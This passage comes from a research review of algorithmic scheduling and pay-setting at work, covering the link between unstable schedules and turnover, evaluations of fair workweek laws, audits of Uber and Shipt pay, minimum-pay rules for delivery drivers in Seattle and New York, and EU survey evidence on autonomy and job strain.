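The best-known evidence comes from *Uncertain Time*, in which Choper, Schneider and Harknett (2019) surveyed hourly workers at large American retail and food chains in spring 2017 and contacted them again about seven months later. By then 30.3% had left their jobs, equivalent to about 52% a year, close to the official rate of 53% for the sector. Of those who left, 88.5% said they had quit.

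Workers with less stable schedules were more likely to leave, even after the researchers adjusted for wages, hours, length of service and other differences:

| Schedule at the first survey | Left within about seven months |
|---|---|
| At least one cancelled shift in the past month | 41% |
| No cancelled shift | 27% |
| At least one on-call shift in the past month | 34% |
| No on-call shift | 27% |
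| Three days' notice or less | 37% |
| Two weeks' notice or more | 24% |

Low job satisfaction and conflict with family duties explained most of the link between unstable hours and turnover. Nearly half of the workers who quit cited a better job as a reason, 31% a bad manager and 26% a bad schedule. They could give more than one reason.

These figures don't prove that unstable schedules cause people to quit. A store that cancels shifts may be losing customers, and its staff may leave because they expect it to close. Only 47% of the original sample answered the second survey, although people with unstable schedules were about as likely to respond as others. The journal version by Choper, Schneider and Harknett (2022) also has a narrower finding, with a strong link only for the roughly one-third of workers whose schedules were relatively unstable.

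Bergman, David and Song (2021) provide better evidence of cause from a different occupation, using work logs of nurses who visit patients at home. To separate the effect of the schedule from a nurse's own reasons for leaving, they looked at schedule changes caused by colleagues taking time off. A colleague's holiday can disrupt a nurse's week but shouldn't otherwise make her want to resign. More volatile schedules substantially increased quitting. But covering for absent colleagues may also mean more work, and the method can't easily separate the effect of a heavier workload from that of a more volatile schedule.

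Leaving a job doesn't always make people better off. In the 2019 version, workers who had left their jobs by the second survey were earning $130 a week less than those who stayed, counting the unemployed as earning nothing. The 2022 version attributes the losses to unemployment and finds that people who left moderately unstable schedules earned more once they found another job. An employer's turnover rate therefore includes both people who moved to better jobs and people who lost several weeks' income.

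### Laws that require notice

San Francisco introduced the first American law against just-in-time scheduling in 2015. Eight other municipalities and the state of Oregon have followed. These "fair workweek" laws mostly cover large retail and food chains. Nearly all require 14 days' notice of a schedule and extra pay for later changes. Most also let workers refuse to open a store the morning after closing it (a "clopening"). Many require employers to offer extra hours to existing staff before hiring.

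Like the scheduling formula's penalty for changes, the extra pay discourages employers from changing shifts but doesn't forbid it. In Seattle, an employer that cancels a shift must pay half the wages for the lost hours. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, cancelling a six-hour shift used to save the employer $120 and now saves $60.

Kristen Harknett, Daniel Schneider and Véronique Irwin evaluated Seattle's scheduling law in 2021. They compared 1,942 surveys from Seattle with 15,747 from similar cities without such laws, according to Equitable Growth's *New study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences shows*. Relative to the other cities, the share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 11 percentage points, on-call shifts fell by 7 points and "clopenings" (closing one night and opening the next morning) fell by 6. Workers also slept better and reported less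 material hardship, but their psychological distress did not change significantly. Almost half still had less than two weeks' notice, so many employers were probably breaking the law. The researchers had little data from before the law, so it is hard to check whether trends in Seattle already differed from those in the other cities.

*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) is now the largest evaluation. It covers the laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia and uses answers from 87,123 workers at 217 large firms between 2017 and 2023. It analyzes each law separately, comparing changes after the law took effect with changes in places that never adopted one. This avoids the error that Baker and colleagues describe in older studies of changes introduced at different times.

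Two weeks' notice became 13 percentage points more common, from a starting level of 45%. Clopenings fell by 8 points and changes to shift times by about 7, although the result for shift times is weaker when the data are weighted in other ways. Cancelled and on-call shifts didn't fall significantly, which matters for turnover because a cancelled shift was one of the strongest predictors of leaving in the study by Choper and colleagues.

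Results differed widely between places with similar laws. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 percentage points in New York City's fast-food chains but only about 5 in Philadelphia. Schneider and colleagues suggest that enforcement explains the difference, since New York has won the largest and most publicised settlements. But they did not measure enforcement directly, and New York's law also differs in covering fast food separately. A 2026 Los Angeles evaluation, which Schneider and Harknett summarise, found even bigger effects on some outcomes, including a 17-point fall in cancelled shifts, but its small sample makes the estimates imprecise. Schneider and Harknett worked on three of the nine evaluations in their review, including the Los Angeles one.

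More notice also doesn't guarantee regular hours, because an employer can obey the law by publishing an erratic schedule earlier. A 2023 study of three large retailers by Caleb Kwon and Ananth Raman found that notice increased by 35% in Chicago and 6% in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, but the days and times that people worked did not become any more consistent from week to week.

### Did employers cut hours instead?

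Critics of these laws predict that employers will schedule fewer hours to avoid paying for changes. The main support comes from *Predictive Scheduling Laws Do Not Promote Full Time Work* (Yelowitz, 2022), which used a large government survey covering 2014 to 2020. After such laws took effect in San Francisco, Seattle, New York City and Oregon, the share of workers in part-time jobs rose by 9.2 percentage points. People who were part-time for economic reasons, such as slack business or failing to find full-time work, accounted for 6.3 of those points.

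The survey doesn't show which workers the laws covered, so Yelowitz had to assume that people worked in the city where they lived and infer coverage mainly from their industry. Schneider and colleagues, who knew each worker's employer and usually the store's location, found that average weekly hours fell by only 0.37, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

That result alone doesn't refute Yelowitz, because its margin of error allows a fall of up to about 1.8 hours. If 9.2% of covered workers had moved to part-time jobs and each had lost 15 hours a week, the average would have fallen by about 1.4 hours. But many people in Yelowitz's sample weren't covered. If only half were, and the laws caused the whole increase, about 18% of covered workers must have moved to part-time jobs. The average would then have fallen by about 2.8 hours, well outside the margin of error. The two studies are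 therefore hard to reconcile, and the one with better information on coverage deserves more weight.

Other studies looked for job losses. A 2025 study of New York's fast-food law by Joseph Pickens and Aaron Sojourner found no effect on employment. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* suggests that this is because two effects tend to cancel out. Penalties for cutting shifts encourage employers to schedule fewer people at first, while penalties for adding shifts encourage them to schedule more. In Oregon, a 2026 study by Anja Gruber also found no overall effect on employment or hours, but some of its models showed small gains for men and losses for women. This might be because managers regard men as easier to schedule under the new rules, or because men put up with unlawful changes more often.

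There is little evidence so far that the laws reduce turnover. Schneider and colleagues found that average length of service fell slightly, though it should rise over time if more people stayed. Extra hiring could also lower it, so the fall doesn't prove that more people quit. HR Dive reports an analysis by the Illinois Economic Policy Institute and a University of Illinois labour programme that found lower turnover in Oregon's covered industries than the national average. Without the same comparison from before the law, this is very weak evidence of the law's effect.

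### Turnover under monitoring and quotas

Schedules affect turnover mostly through quits, whereas a quota can also raise it through dismissals. A single turnover rate doesn't separate the two. In the earlier invented example, software flags the slowest 5% of 400 pickers, or 20 people, every week. If one flag in ten ends in dismissal, the warehouse dismisses two people a week and 104 a year, equal to 26% of its picking jobs. New recruits are usually slower, so some of the 104 will be people hired to replace workers dismissed earlier.

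The difference between quits and dismissals is also less clear than payroll codes make it look. A picker with two warnings may resign before she gets a third, and the employer will record a quit. Injuries can also lead to recorded quits, as they did for some former Amazon workers in Gutelius and Pinto's survey. The 88.5% share of quits in retail and food service shouldn't be applied to warehouses, where employers may enforce quotas much more strictly.

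Not all monitoring makes workers leave. The Nairobi minibus drivers mostly wanted to keep their trackers, and the gains from theft-detection software in restaurants came mainly from servers who stayed. But neither system singled out the slowest workers for dismissal.

Direct evidence on how much quotas add to warehouse turnover is scarce. Amazon's high staff turnover can't settle the question, because pay, commuting distances and rival employers also affect it. An employer with good records could find out by comparing pickers who fall just inside the slowest 5% with those just outside. They work at almost the same speed, but only those inside the 5% get a warning. If more of them leave in the next month, the warning is the likely cause. A works council or regulator could ask for this comparison, with quits and dismissals counted separately and each leaver's recent warnings attached. (On platforms,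 the nearest equivalent of a dismissal is deactivating a worker's account, which often doesn't appear in turnover figures at all.)

### What extra turnover costs

All the numbers in this example are invented, except the sales figure taken from Gap. A retailer with 1,000 jobs installs software that matches shifts more closely to demand. Turnover rises from 60% to 75%, so the company has to replace 750 people a year instead of 600. Each replacement costs $5,000 in recruitment, training and slower work at the start:

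150 × $5,000 = $750,000 a year

The average job has 25 paid hours a week, or 1,300 a year, and each hour costs the company $20. The annual labour cost for 1,000 jobs is therefore 1,000 × 1,300 × $20 = $26 million. The software has to save 2.9% of labour hours to cover the cost of the extra turnover, before counting its own price.

A small loss of sales can change the answer. An hour of labour brought in about $125 of sales at the Gap stores in the trial. At that rate, the retailer sells $162.5 million of goods a year. If it keeps 40% of each sale after paying for the goods, a 1% drop in sales costs it $650,000.

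| Outcome | Saved labour | Cost of extra turnover | Cost of lost sales | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% fewer hours | $520,000 | $750,000 | $0 | −$230,000 |
| 4% fewer hours | $1,040,000 | $750,000 | $0 | +$290,000 |
| 4% fewer hours, sales down 1% | $1,040,000 | $750,000 | $650,000 | −$360,000 |

The $5,000 replacement cost affects the result most. If the work takes a day to learn and replacing a worker costs $1,000, the company needs to save only 0.6% of hours to break even. The calculation also assumes that the software caused the whole rise in turnover, and it omits workers' losses, such as weeks without pay between jobs.

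### Why some employers accept it

High turnover can cost an employer less than reducing it would, if the jobs are simple and applicants are plentiful. Quits also let the employer shrink its staff without dismissing anyone, and where pay or benefits rise with length of service, new workers cost less than those they replace. If a quota pushes out slow workers, average output may rise too, at least until the employer runs short of recruits.

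Some employers prefer a large part-time workforce for similar reasons. The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-leaning think tank, cites a Walmart executive's 2005 memo, obtained by The New York Times. At the time, 80% of Walmart's staff worked full-time, and the executive proposed hiring more part-timers to save money. The memo is evidence of one company's reasoning two decades ago, but employers still have the same incentive wherever part-timers cost less in benefits or are easier to schedule around forecast demand.

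Other employers accept high turnover because they don't see what it costs. At Gap, headquarters set each store's budget of labour hours, and a store that exceeded it appeared in red in an email to the whole district. No such email went out when an experienced salesperson left. Managers said they usually received 8 to 12 paid hours to train a recruit, which all of them considered too few. The short training later led to mislabelled goods and untidy shelves, which were part of the cost of turnover. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that turnover at one department-store chain may have cost as much as 20% of payroll.

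If a store loses sales because it has too few experienced people, the software will use those low sales to plan the same week next year and allocate too few hours again. Short, unpredictable hours also limit who applies. Nearly half of the Gap part-timers surveyed had a second job, so they often couldn't stay late when needed. Some managers who wanted to offer longer hours found their staff were no longer available. By late 2017 Gap had begun to offer extra hours to existing staff before hiring, but it had also cut its notice of schedules from two weeks to ten days when the trial ended.

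## Effects on pay and on differences in pay

A worker with unstable hours has an unstable income even if her hourly wage never changes. Software can also change how much she earns per hour. Pay may fall, differ between workers doing the same work, or become hard to predict from week to week, and any of these can happen without the others. A company that cuts every rate by 10% lowers average pay but treats everyone alike, while one that replaces a flat rate with variable offers may leave the average unchanged.

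### Gaps between workers and swings in one worker's pay

The usual measure of how far pay is spread out is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If everyone works the same number of hours, the variance of hourly pay splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the workers' averages + average of each worker's own variance

The between-worker part shows how far some people earn more than others over the whole period. The within-worker part shows how much each person's pay moves from hour to hour. In this invented case, two drivers each work two hours:

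| | First hour | Second hour | Average | Own variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | $10 | $30 | $20 | 100 |
| Driver B | $20 | $20 | $20 | 0 |

Suppose driver A earns $10 in one hour and $30 in the next, while driver B earns $20 in both. Both average $20, so the between-worker variance is zero, and the total variance is the within-worker variance of (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50. If driver A had instead earned $15 in both hours and driver B $25 in both, the between-worker variance would be 25 and the within-worker variance zero. An equal-pay claim would concern the difference between drivers in the second case, but a driver with rent due soon may be more worried about the hourly variation in the first.

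Over a short period, pay differences caused by luck can be mistaken for inequality. Suppose all drivers are identical, their hourly pay has a standard deviation of $10, and each hour is independent. Over 25 hours, a driver's average hourly pay would still typically be about $2 above or below the mean.

Pay can also be predictable even when within-worker variance is large. Driver A can plan around a $10 hour and a $30 hour if she knows in advance which is which. Measuring predictability requires a separate test of how well a worker could have forecast her pay.

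### How software changes pay

Software that measures individual output lets an employer pay for it. Suppose two pickers handle 90 and 110 items an hour and both earn $20. If the warehouse switches to 20 cents an item, they earn $18 and $22. The average is the same, but a gap has opened between them. (AI guidance that mainly helps novices would narrow such a gap, and close monitoring may also lower pay by removing an employer's reason to pay extra for effort it can't see.)

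Software can also tailor each offer to what the worker is likely to accept. Kala (2025) compares this with first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most they are willing to pay. A platform can learn about workers' preferences from its records of when they log in, how long they wait and which jobs they turn down.

Finally, software can steer good jobs to some workers while paying everyone the same rate per job. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) reports that delivery-app drivers who decline offers typically get fewer and worse ones afterwards. Comparing pay per job would miss this, so an assessor needs pay per hour, including waiting time.

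### Unequal pay from a single formula

A gap in earnings doesn't by itself show that software treats people differently. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021, *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*) studied more than a million American Uber drivers. They found that men earned about 7% more per hour than women, even though the pay formula took no account of sex.

A third of the gap arose because men had driven for Uber longer on average, and drivers earn more as they learn where and when to work. Half came from men driving 2.2% faster. The rest arose because men drove in places with shorter waits and more surge pricing, the higher fares that Uber charges when demand is high. Cook and colleagues found no sign that discrimination by customers contributed.

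The drivers in this study worked before Uber moved to individually calculated offers, so the result can't show that current systems are neutral. It does identify factors an auditor can adjust for before blaming an algorithm. Whether to adjust for all of them is partly a question of values, because a formula that rewards speed could itself be a problem, at least for safety.

### Uber before and after dynamic pricing

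*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a change in algorithmic pay-setting. Until 2023, Uber's British fares depended on time and distance, and the company kept a fixed 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. For each trip, Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using the location, the time, the likelihood that either of them will cancel, and factors it doesn't disclose.

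The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of their data. The 258 drivers who took part had made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Average hourly pay fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before fuel and other costs. These figures count all the time a driver was logged in and available. Pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91, if only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one is counted, as Uber prefers.

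Dividing one set of figures by the other shows that drivers were on a job for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. If the share had stayed at 60%, they would have earned about £21.50 an hour, so roughly £2.50 of the £3.14 fall came from extra waiting. That weakens the case against the pricing algorithm, because waiting also increases when a platform recruits more drivers, and drivers told the researchers that Uber had done so. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing.

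Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and called some of the claims "totally false". It said that drivers see what a trip pays before they accept it, and that its average weekly share of fares had been stable for several years. The study's findings partly support the claim of a stable share, since Uber's mean share per trip stayed at 25%, though the median rose to 29%.

Uber's average share per trip can stay the same while its share of total fares grows. For example, if Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare, its shares of 10% and 40% average 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips. They also estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. But the earlier figure is a poor baseline because it covers January 2020 to February 2022, which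 includes the pandemic and ends a year before dynamic pricing began.

The evidence on inequality between drivers is weaker than the paper suggests. Of 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues plot the two groups' pay over time and show that it was similar before 2023 and then diverged. But they grouped drivers by whether their pay later rose or fell, so the lines would have diverged even if luck had decided who gained. The groups' pay moved closer together again towards the end of 2024, as one would expect if luck played a part. A better test would compare the variance of drivers' average pay before and after the change, or group drivers in the same way around a date when there was no such change.

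To test how predictable pay was, the researchers trained a model on more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day, from one year's trips, then used it to predict pay in another year. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

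The score collapsed for 2023 and recovered for 2024. Experienced drivers may therefore have lost much of what they knew about which trips paid well, though Binns and colleagues accept that they could probably relearn it. The collapse is also hard to interpret, because a model trained on 2017 data predicted 2023 pay fairly well (0.79), so some of the old patterns must have remained. In early 2022, Uber also changed what one of its fare fields recorded, then changed it back a year later, which may have made the model less accurate.

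The fall in average pay is the best supported of the three findings. But the 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 British drivers, may not be typical, because people who sign up with a campaign group are more likely to have had trouble with Uber.

### What workers' own audits found

In 2020 the American grocery-delivery company Shipt replaced a published pay formula, $5 plus 7.5% of the value of the order, with one it didn't disclose. Workers sent screenshots of their pay to an automated phone number, and Calacci and Pentland (2022) analysed 5,271 orders from 140 of them. Because the old formula was public, the researchers could calculate what it would have paid for each order completed under the new one. This avoids most of the problems of a before-and-after comparison, since both pay figures are for the same worker, order and week.

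Shipt's new formula paid an average of $0.57 more per order, but 42% of the workers earned less than under the old one, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same workers lost week after week, so the losses weren't just random variation. Shipt could truthfully have said that average pay had gone up, which would have hidden these losses.

The study can't explain who lost pay or why, because apart from pay the researchers knew only where people worked. A fairer formula would also create losers if the old one had overpaid for quick, expensive orders. The audit classed an order as paid under the new formula whenever the pay differed from what the old formula would have given, so some misread screenshots may have counted as changes in pay. Pay per order looked more variable under the new formula, but its standard deviation was about 38% of the mean, compared with 39% before. The new formula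 redistributed pay between workers without making pay per order more unequal overall.

Later audits have looked at commissions. For *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado union to collect data on 76,625 Uber rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. Uber kept 30% on average, less than the 55% the drivers had guessed but more than the 21% they considered fair. Its share peaked at around 44% in 2021 and 2022, fell to about 24% in 2024 and then started to rise.

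Passengers paid an average of $30.64 for rides with surge pricing, compared with $24.71 for all rides, and Uber's average fee was $10.38 instead of $7.44. Uber therefore collected about half of the extra fare, although many drivers see surge as a bonus for themselves. The 30% estimate of Uber's share of fares is probably somewhat too high, because Calacci and colleagues left out rides on which Uber lost money. In the British data, Uber sometimes paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

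A commission also reveals little about a driver's income. Uber's share can fall while drivers earn less, if fares drop or waits get longer.

### Do platforms pay each worker as little as they can?

The legal scholar Veena Dubal gave tailored pay its best-known name, "algorithmic wage discrimination". In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), she argues that platforms use data on each worker's behaviour to personalise pay, possibly down to the least the system predicts the worker will accept. According to the LPE Project's *The House Always Wins*, people with the same skill who do the same work for the same company at the same time can then earn different hourly pay. Dubal considers this unfair even if nobody earns less than the minimum wage, because workers can neither predict nor understand their pay. She compares the experience to gambling.

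Her evidence comes from several years of fieldwork among drivers, which is a good way to learn how they experience the system but can't show what the software calculates. WFDD (2023) describes a more direct test, in which two brothers who drive for Uber opened their apps in the same room. They saw nearly identical jobs, but the app offered one of them slightly more. The test rules out large differences in place and time as the cause, but it can't distinguish a tailored offer from a random pricing experiment. The brothers could only guess at the reason.

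Uber's chief executive came closer to describing the practice in a call with investors in February 2024. He spoke of targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, and of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This confirms that Uber tailors offers to individual drivers, but not that it looks for the lowest pay each driver will accept. His description would also fit a system that sends airport trips to drivers who like them.

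Flexible offers can also help workers, according to a standard economic argument. In an invented example, one driver will accept a trip for $12 and another needs $16, perhaps because he lives further away. The platform has a trip for each and earns the same fare on both.

| Fare per trip | Best single rate for the platform | With tailored offers | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | $16, and both drive | $12 and $16 | The first driver loses $4 |
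| $18 | $12, and only the first drives | $12 and $16 | The second driver gains a trip |

With a $22 fare, the platform would choose a single rate of $16, because it earns $12 from two trips at that rate and only $10 from one trip at $12. Tailoring would therefore lower the first driver's pay. With an $18 fare, a single rate of $12 is more profitable, so the second driver would have no work without tailoring. Tailoring gives him work, but he gains little because $16 is the least he would take. The platform gains from tailoring in both cases.

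Whether tailoring hurts workers therefore depends on the single rate that would replace it. Existing audits can't settle this because they don't show what each driver would have accepted. The argument also depends on drivers being free to decline bad offers. If declining leads to worse offers later, some will accept trips they would otherwise refuse, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what they want.

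The platforms could answer much of this from their own records. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that discrimination by an algorithm should be easier to prove than discrimination by a person, because the algorithm's practices are specified and its outputs are reproducible. But this helps only someone who can run the algorithm. Two brothers with phones can't, but a regulator could require a platform to price the same trip for a thousand real driver profiles and compare the results.

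### Employees outside the platforms

Very little of this evidence covers ordinary employees, and most of that concerns pay for measured performance. It includes the OECD's figures on reward software and the British union representatives' accounts of call scores that affect pay, but neither source shows whether average pay fell or pay gaps between colleagues grew. Safelite's move to pay per window shows how measurement can change pay in a conventional firm, but the company based pay on windows installed, not on what it thought each installer would accept.

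In 2020 the union of IBM's Japanese staff complained that the company wouldn't explain how it used AI to help evaluate staff and decide on raises. In a settlement, IBM agreed to disclose the 40 categories of data involved, Fordham Law News reports. The case shows that such systems are used in salaried office work, but not how the software affected anyone's salary.

Employee status wouldn't rule out personalised pay. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* points out that American law would give drivers a wage floor and overtime pay if they became employees, but an employer could still vary pay above the floor. In practice, conventional employers have less room to tailor pay, because colleagues compare what they earn and most wages are set for months at a time. They have more room with bonuses, shift premiums and starting salaries,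 so researchers should look there first. Payroll records alone would let researchers calculate how much pay varied between workers in the same job, and for each worker over time, before and after the employer adopted an algorithmic system.

### Seattle's minimum pay per delivery

Several American cities have responded to low platform pay by setting minimum rates. Since January 2024, Seattle has required delivery apps to pay at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile for each job, with a minimum of $5 per job, not counting tips.

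An and colleagues followed drivers across several apps from August 2023 to July 2024. They compared people who had mostly worked in Seattle with people who had worked elsewhere in Washington state. For regular drivers, pay per delivery changed as follows:

| | Before the law | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $4.87 | +$4.09 |
| Tips | $5.12 | −$1.51 |
| Adjustments and bonuses | about $0.40 | +$0.91 |
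| Total (estimated separately) | $10.37 | +$3.56 |

Each delivery therefore paid 34% more. But these drivers also completed about 26% fewer deliveries a month, and 1.34 × 0.74 is 0.99, so their monthly earnings stayed about the same. Their working hours didn't fall noticeably either, though that estimate is less precise. Unpaid waits between deliveries grew by around five minutes, and drivers drove farther looking for the next job.

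Apps had added fees of about $5 to Seattle orders, and customers ordered less. The higher pay also attracted new drivers, who within three months were making most of the deliveries. Anyone can join a delivery app, so people keep joining until the longer waits cancel out the higher pay. An and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, which found that when Uber raised its own rates, longer waits exactly offset the rise.

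The result is hard to generalize because even the drivers the study counts as fully exposed made only about half of their deliveries in Seattle, and the study covers only the law's first six months. Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2026) reports more recent gains for drivers, with orders rising by 3.2% and hourly pay by 6.5% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Both periods came after the law began, so these figures show that the market didn't keep shrinking, but they can't show how the law affected pay.

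### New York's couriers and drivers

New York City set an hourly pay standard for restaurant couriers in December 2023. Their average earnings, including tips, have since risen from $10.48 to $27.32 an hour, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026). Weekly orders grew from about 2.6 million to 3.3 million over the same period, so the law didn't destroy demand. These before-and-after figures come from the agency that enforces the law and include no comparison city, but a 161% rise in earnings is too large for inflation or a general trend to explain most of it.

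The hourly average covers only the hours couriers managed to get. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Worker Minimum Wage Shows Promise … For Some, Data Shows* (2024) reported that some workers lost hours as the apps reorganised to use couriers' time more efficiently. A courier whose hourly pay doubles but whose hours halve takes home the same amount, though she has more free time.

The apps could also offset the cost through tips. In the week the standard took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping option to a screen that appeared only after delivery, and the average tip fell from $3.66 to as little as $1.18. Since January 2026, another law has required them to offer tipping at or before checkout, and the average tip rose to $2.29 within four weeks. The pay algorithm had not changed, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed the drop in tips.

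The city's rule for ride-hail drivers, in force since 2019, tries to solve the problem of unpaid waiting. It divides the basic minimum pay for each trip by the utilisation rate, the share of drivers' logged-in time that they spend with a passenger. In an example from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers have a passenger half of the time, so a trip worth $20 under the basic rates must pay $20 ÷ 0.5 = $40. Companies that sign up too many drivers have to pay more per trip, which should discourage them from doing so.

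Starting in May 2024, Uber and then Lyft turned to a cheaper way to raise the utilisation rate. They locked drivers out of their apps, because a locked-out driver doesn't count as waiting. If drivers log two million hours and carry passengers for one million, utilisation is 50%. Locking them out for 400,000 of the idle hours raises it to 62.5% without any extra trips. The companies first said they did this when demand was low, but a Bloomberg investigation found lockouts at nearly all hours, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*.

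The commission says the lockouts reduced many drivers' income. The companies blame the formula for the lockouts, and a Lyft spokesperson told City Limits that the formula forces companies to limit when drivers can earn. Both accounts are plausible, since the rule created an incentive to lock drivers out and the companies chose to restrict existing drivers after years of recruiting new ones. In June 2025 the commission changed how it calculates utilisation and added protections against lockouts. Its proposal included 72 hours' notice before a company could restrict access.

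Uber says it stopped taking on new drivers in the city in January 2025, and Lyft has a waiting list. This protects the pay of people who already drive but makes it harder for others to start. An and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable, because minimum pay per job can raise earnings only if something limits how many people share the jobs. To see who gains and who loses, a city would need data on each worker's weekly earnings, logged-in hours and failed attempts to log in, including data on people who have stopped working on the app.

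## Effects on autonomy, work pace and strain

Payroll and login records can show what workers earn, but not their autonomy or job strain, which researchers usually have to ask them about. Autonomy is workers' say over the order, method, pace and timing of their work. Job strain occurs when the demands of a job exceed the resources workers have to meet them, such as support from the organisation, a chance to use their skills, or autonomy.

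According to Robert Karasek's 1979 theory, which Siegel and colleagues use in their meta-analysis, heavy demands put workers in a state of arousal that becomes harmful if they have too little freedom to release it. For example, a picker who has just lifted several heavy boxes can take the next few items slowly if she controls her own pace, but not if a device counts down the seconds to each pick. Software can therefore increase strain by adding demands or by removing the freedom that makes them bearable.

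### What a worker's answer can show

In the AIM-WORK survey, autonomy means having a say over the order, method and speed of one's work. Separate questions cover flexible hours and breaks. The answers are good evidence of what workers experience, but much weaker evidence of how software changed their jobs. A worker who has carried a scanner since her first day can't know how much freedom the job would offer without it. As in the injury surveys, people who are struggling may notice monitoring that others overlook, and those who have quit aren't surveyed.

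Studies also define autonomy differently. Psychologists often measure it by asking whether monitoring makes people feel controlled or too closely observed, but someone can feel watched and still decide how to do her job. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), which covers nearly 4,000 online platform workers in 15 EU countries, about 14% could choose their tasks freely but worked under intensive monitoring of their time, screens and messages. These workers might score high on the AIM-WORK measure of autonomy and low on the psychologists' measure.

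### Software that directs the work and sets its pace

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) provide the most detailed comparison of individual practices, using AIM-WORK answers from all 27 EU countries in an analysis for the Joint Research Centre. Overall, algorithmic management is associated with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress, most strongly when software regulates how people carry out tasks and how fast they work. Outcomes tend to be worse for workers subject to several practices at once. But the size and even the direction of the links depend on the practice, so an average across all practices is not very informative.

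Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues sorted the practices in the same survey into direction (including automated shifts, tasks and instructions) and evaluation (including rankings and rewards). Both correlate very weakly with autonomy (−0.04 each) and stress (0.03 for direction and −0.01 for evaluation). These correlations are not adjusted for occupation or industry.

They probably understate the effect of pace-setting, for two reasons. The measure of direction mostly reflects automated shifts and instructions, and pace counts for much less in it. Pace-setting is also rare, and a rare practice can have only a small correlation with anything. For a practice that a worker either is or isn't under, the correlation is

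correlation = difference between the groups × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of workers under the practice, and the difference is in standard deviations. Only 5% of EU workers say a device sets their speed, so the square root is about 0.22. If those workers had 0.3 standard deviations less autonomy than everyone else (an invented figure), the correlation would still be only −0.07.

Comparing groups of workers directly avoids this problem. The next table shows how far each group is from the average of all workers, in standard deviations. The office and physical forms each include several combinations of practices, so their figures are averages weighted by the number of people working under each combination.

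| Group | Stress | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Digital tools, but none of the practices below | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| Office form: monitoring of computer activity, plus evaluation | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Physical form: tracking of people's location or movement, plus direction | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| All of these practices at once | +0.21 | −0.27 |

If autonomy scores follow a bell curve, the average worker subject to all the practices has about as much autonomy as someone at the 40th percentile of the workforce. The difference is noticeable, but only 2% of workers are subject to all the practices. The physical form stands out more for stress than for lost autonomy.

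People who use no digital tools have below-average autonomy and the lowest stress in the table. Jobs without software can also leave workers little freedom, perhaps because a supervisor or a fixed routine determines the work. The low stress suggests that low autonomy is easier to bear when demands are modest, as Karasek's theory predicts.

### Monitoring in jobs that are already hard

Eurofound's October 2026 report uses a different survey and examines algorithmic task allocation, scheduling and performance monitoring. Employees subject to these report higher demands of almost every kind, especially workload, time pressure and emotional effort, and generally more job strain. The link with strain is stronger for scheduling and performance monitoring than for task allocation.

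Eurofound then asked whether each function makes a strained job even worse for the person in it. This requires a model with an interaction, which in simplified form is:

exhaustion = a + b × strain + c × monitoring + d × (strain × monitoring)

Strain and monitoring each equal 1 if present and 0 if not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker with neither scores 30 on exhaustion, strain alone adds 20 points and monitoring alone adds 2. If the two effects only added together, a worker with both would score 52. If she scores 55, the extra 3 points are d, the amount by which monitoring compounds the strain.

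Eurofound found that performance monitoring slightly compounded the effects of strain. Together, the two came with more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than their separate effects would account for. Task allocation neither worsened nor relieved the effects of strain. Scheduling slightly relieved them, but this result was only marginally significant and may be due to chance.

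Employees under task allocation report somewhat more strain than others, although task allocation doesn't compound strain. Automated scheduling is among the functions most strongly linked to strain, but it may soften the consequences for people whose jobs are already strained. A works council (a body elected by a firm's employees) judging whether a new rota system is safe should look at both the system's link to strain and its effect on people whose jobs are already strained.

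### Where the surveys agree and conflict

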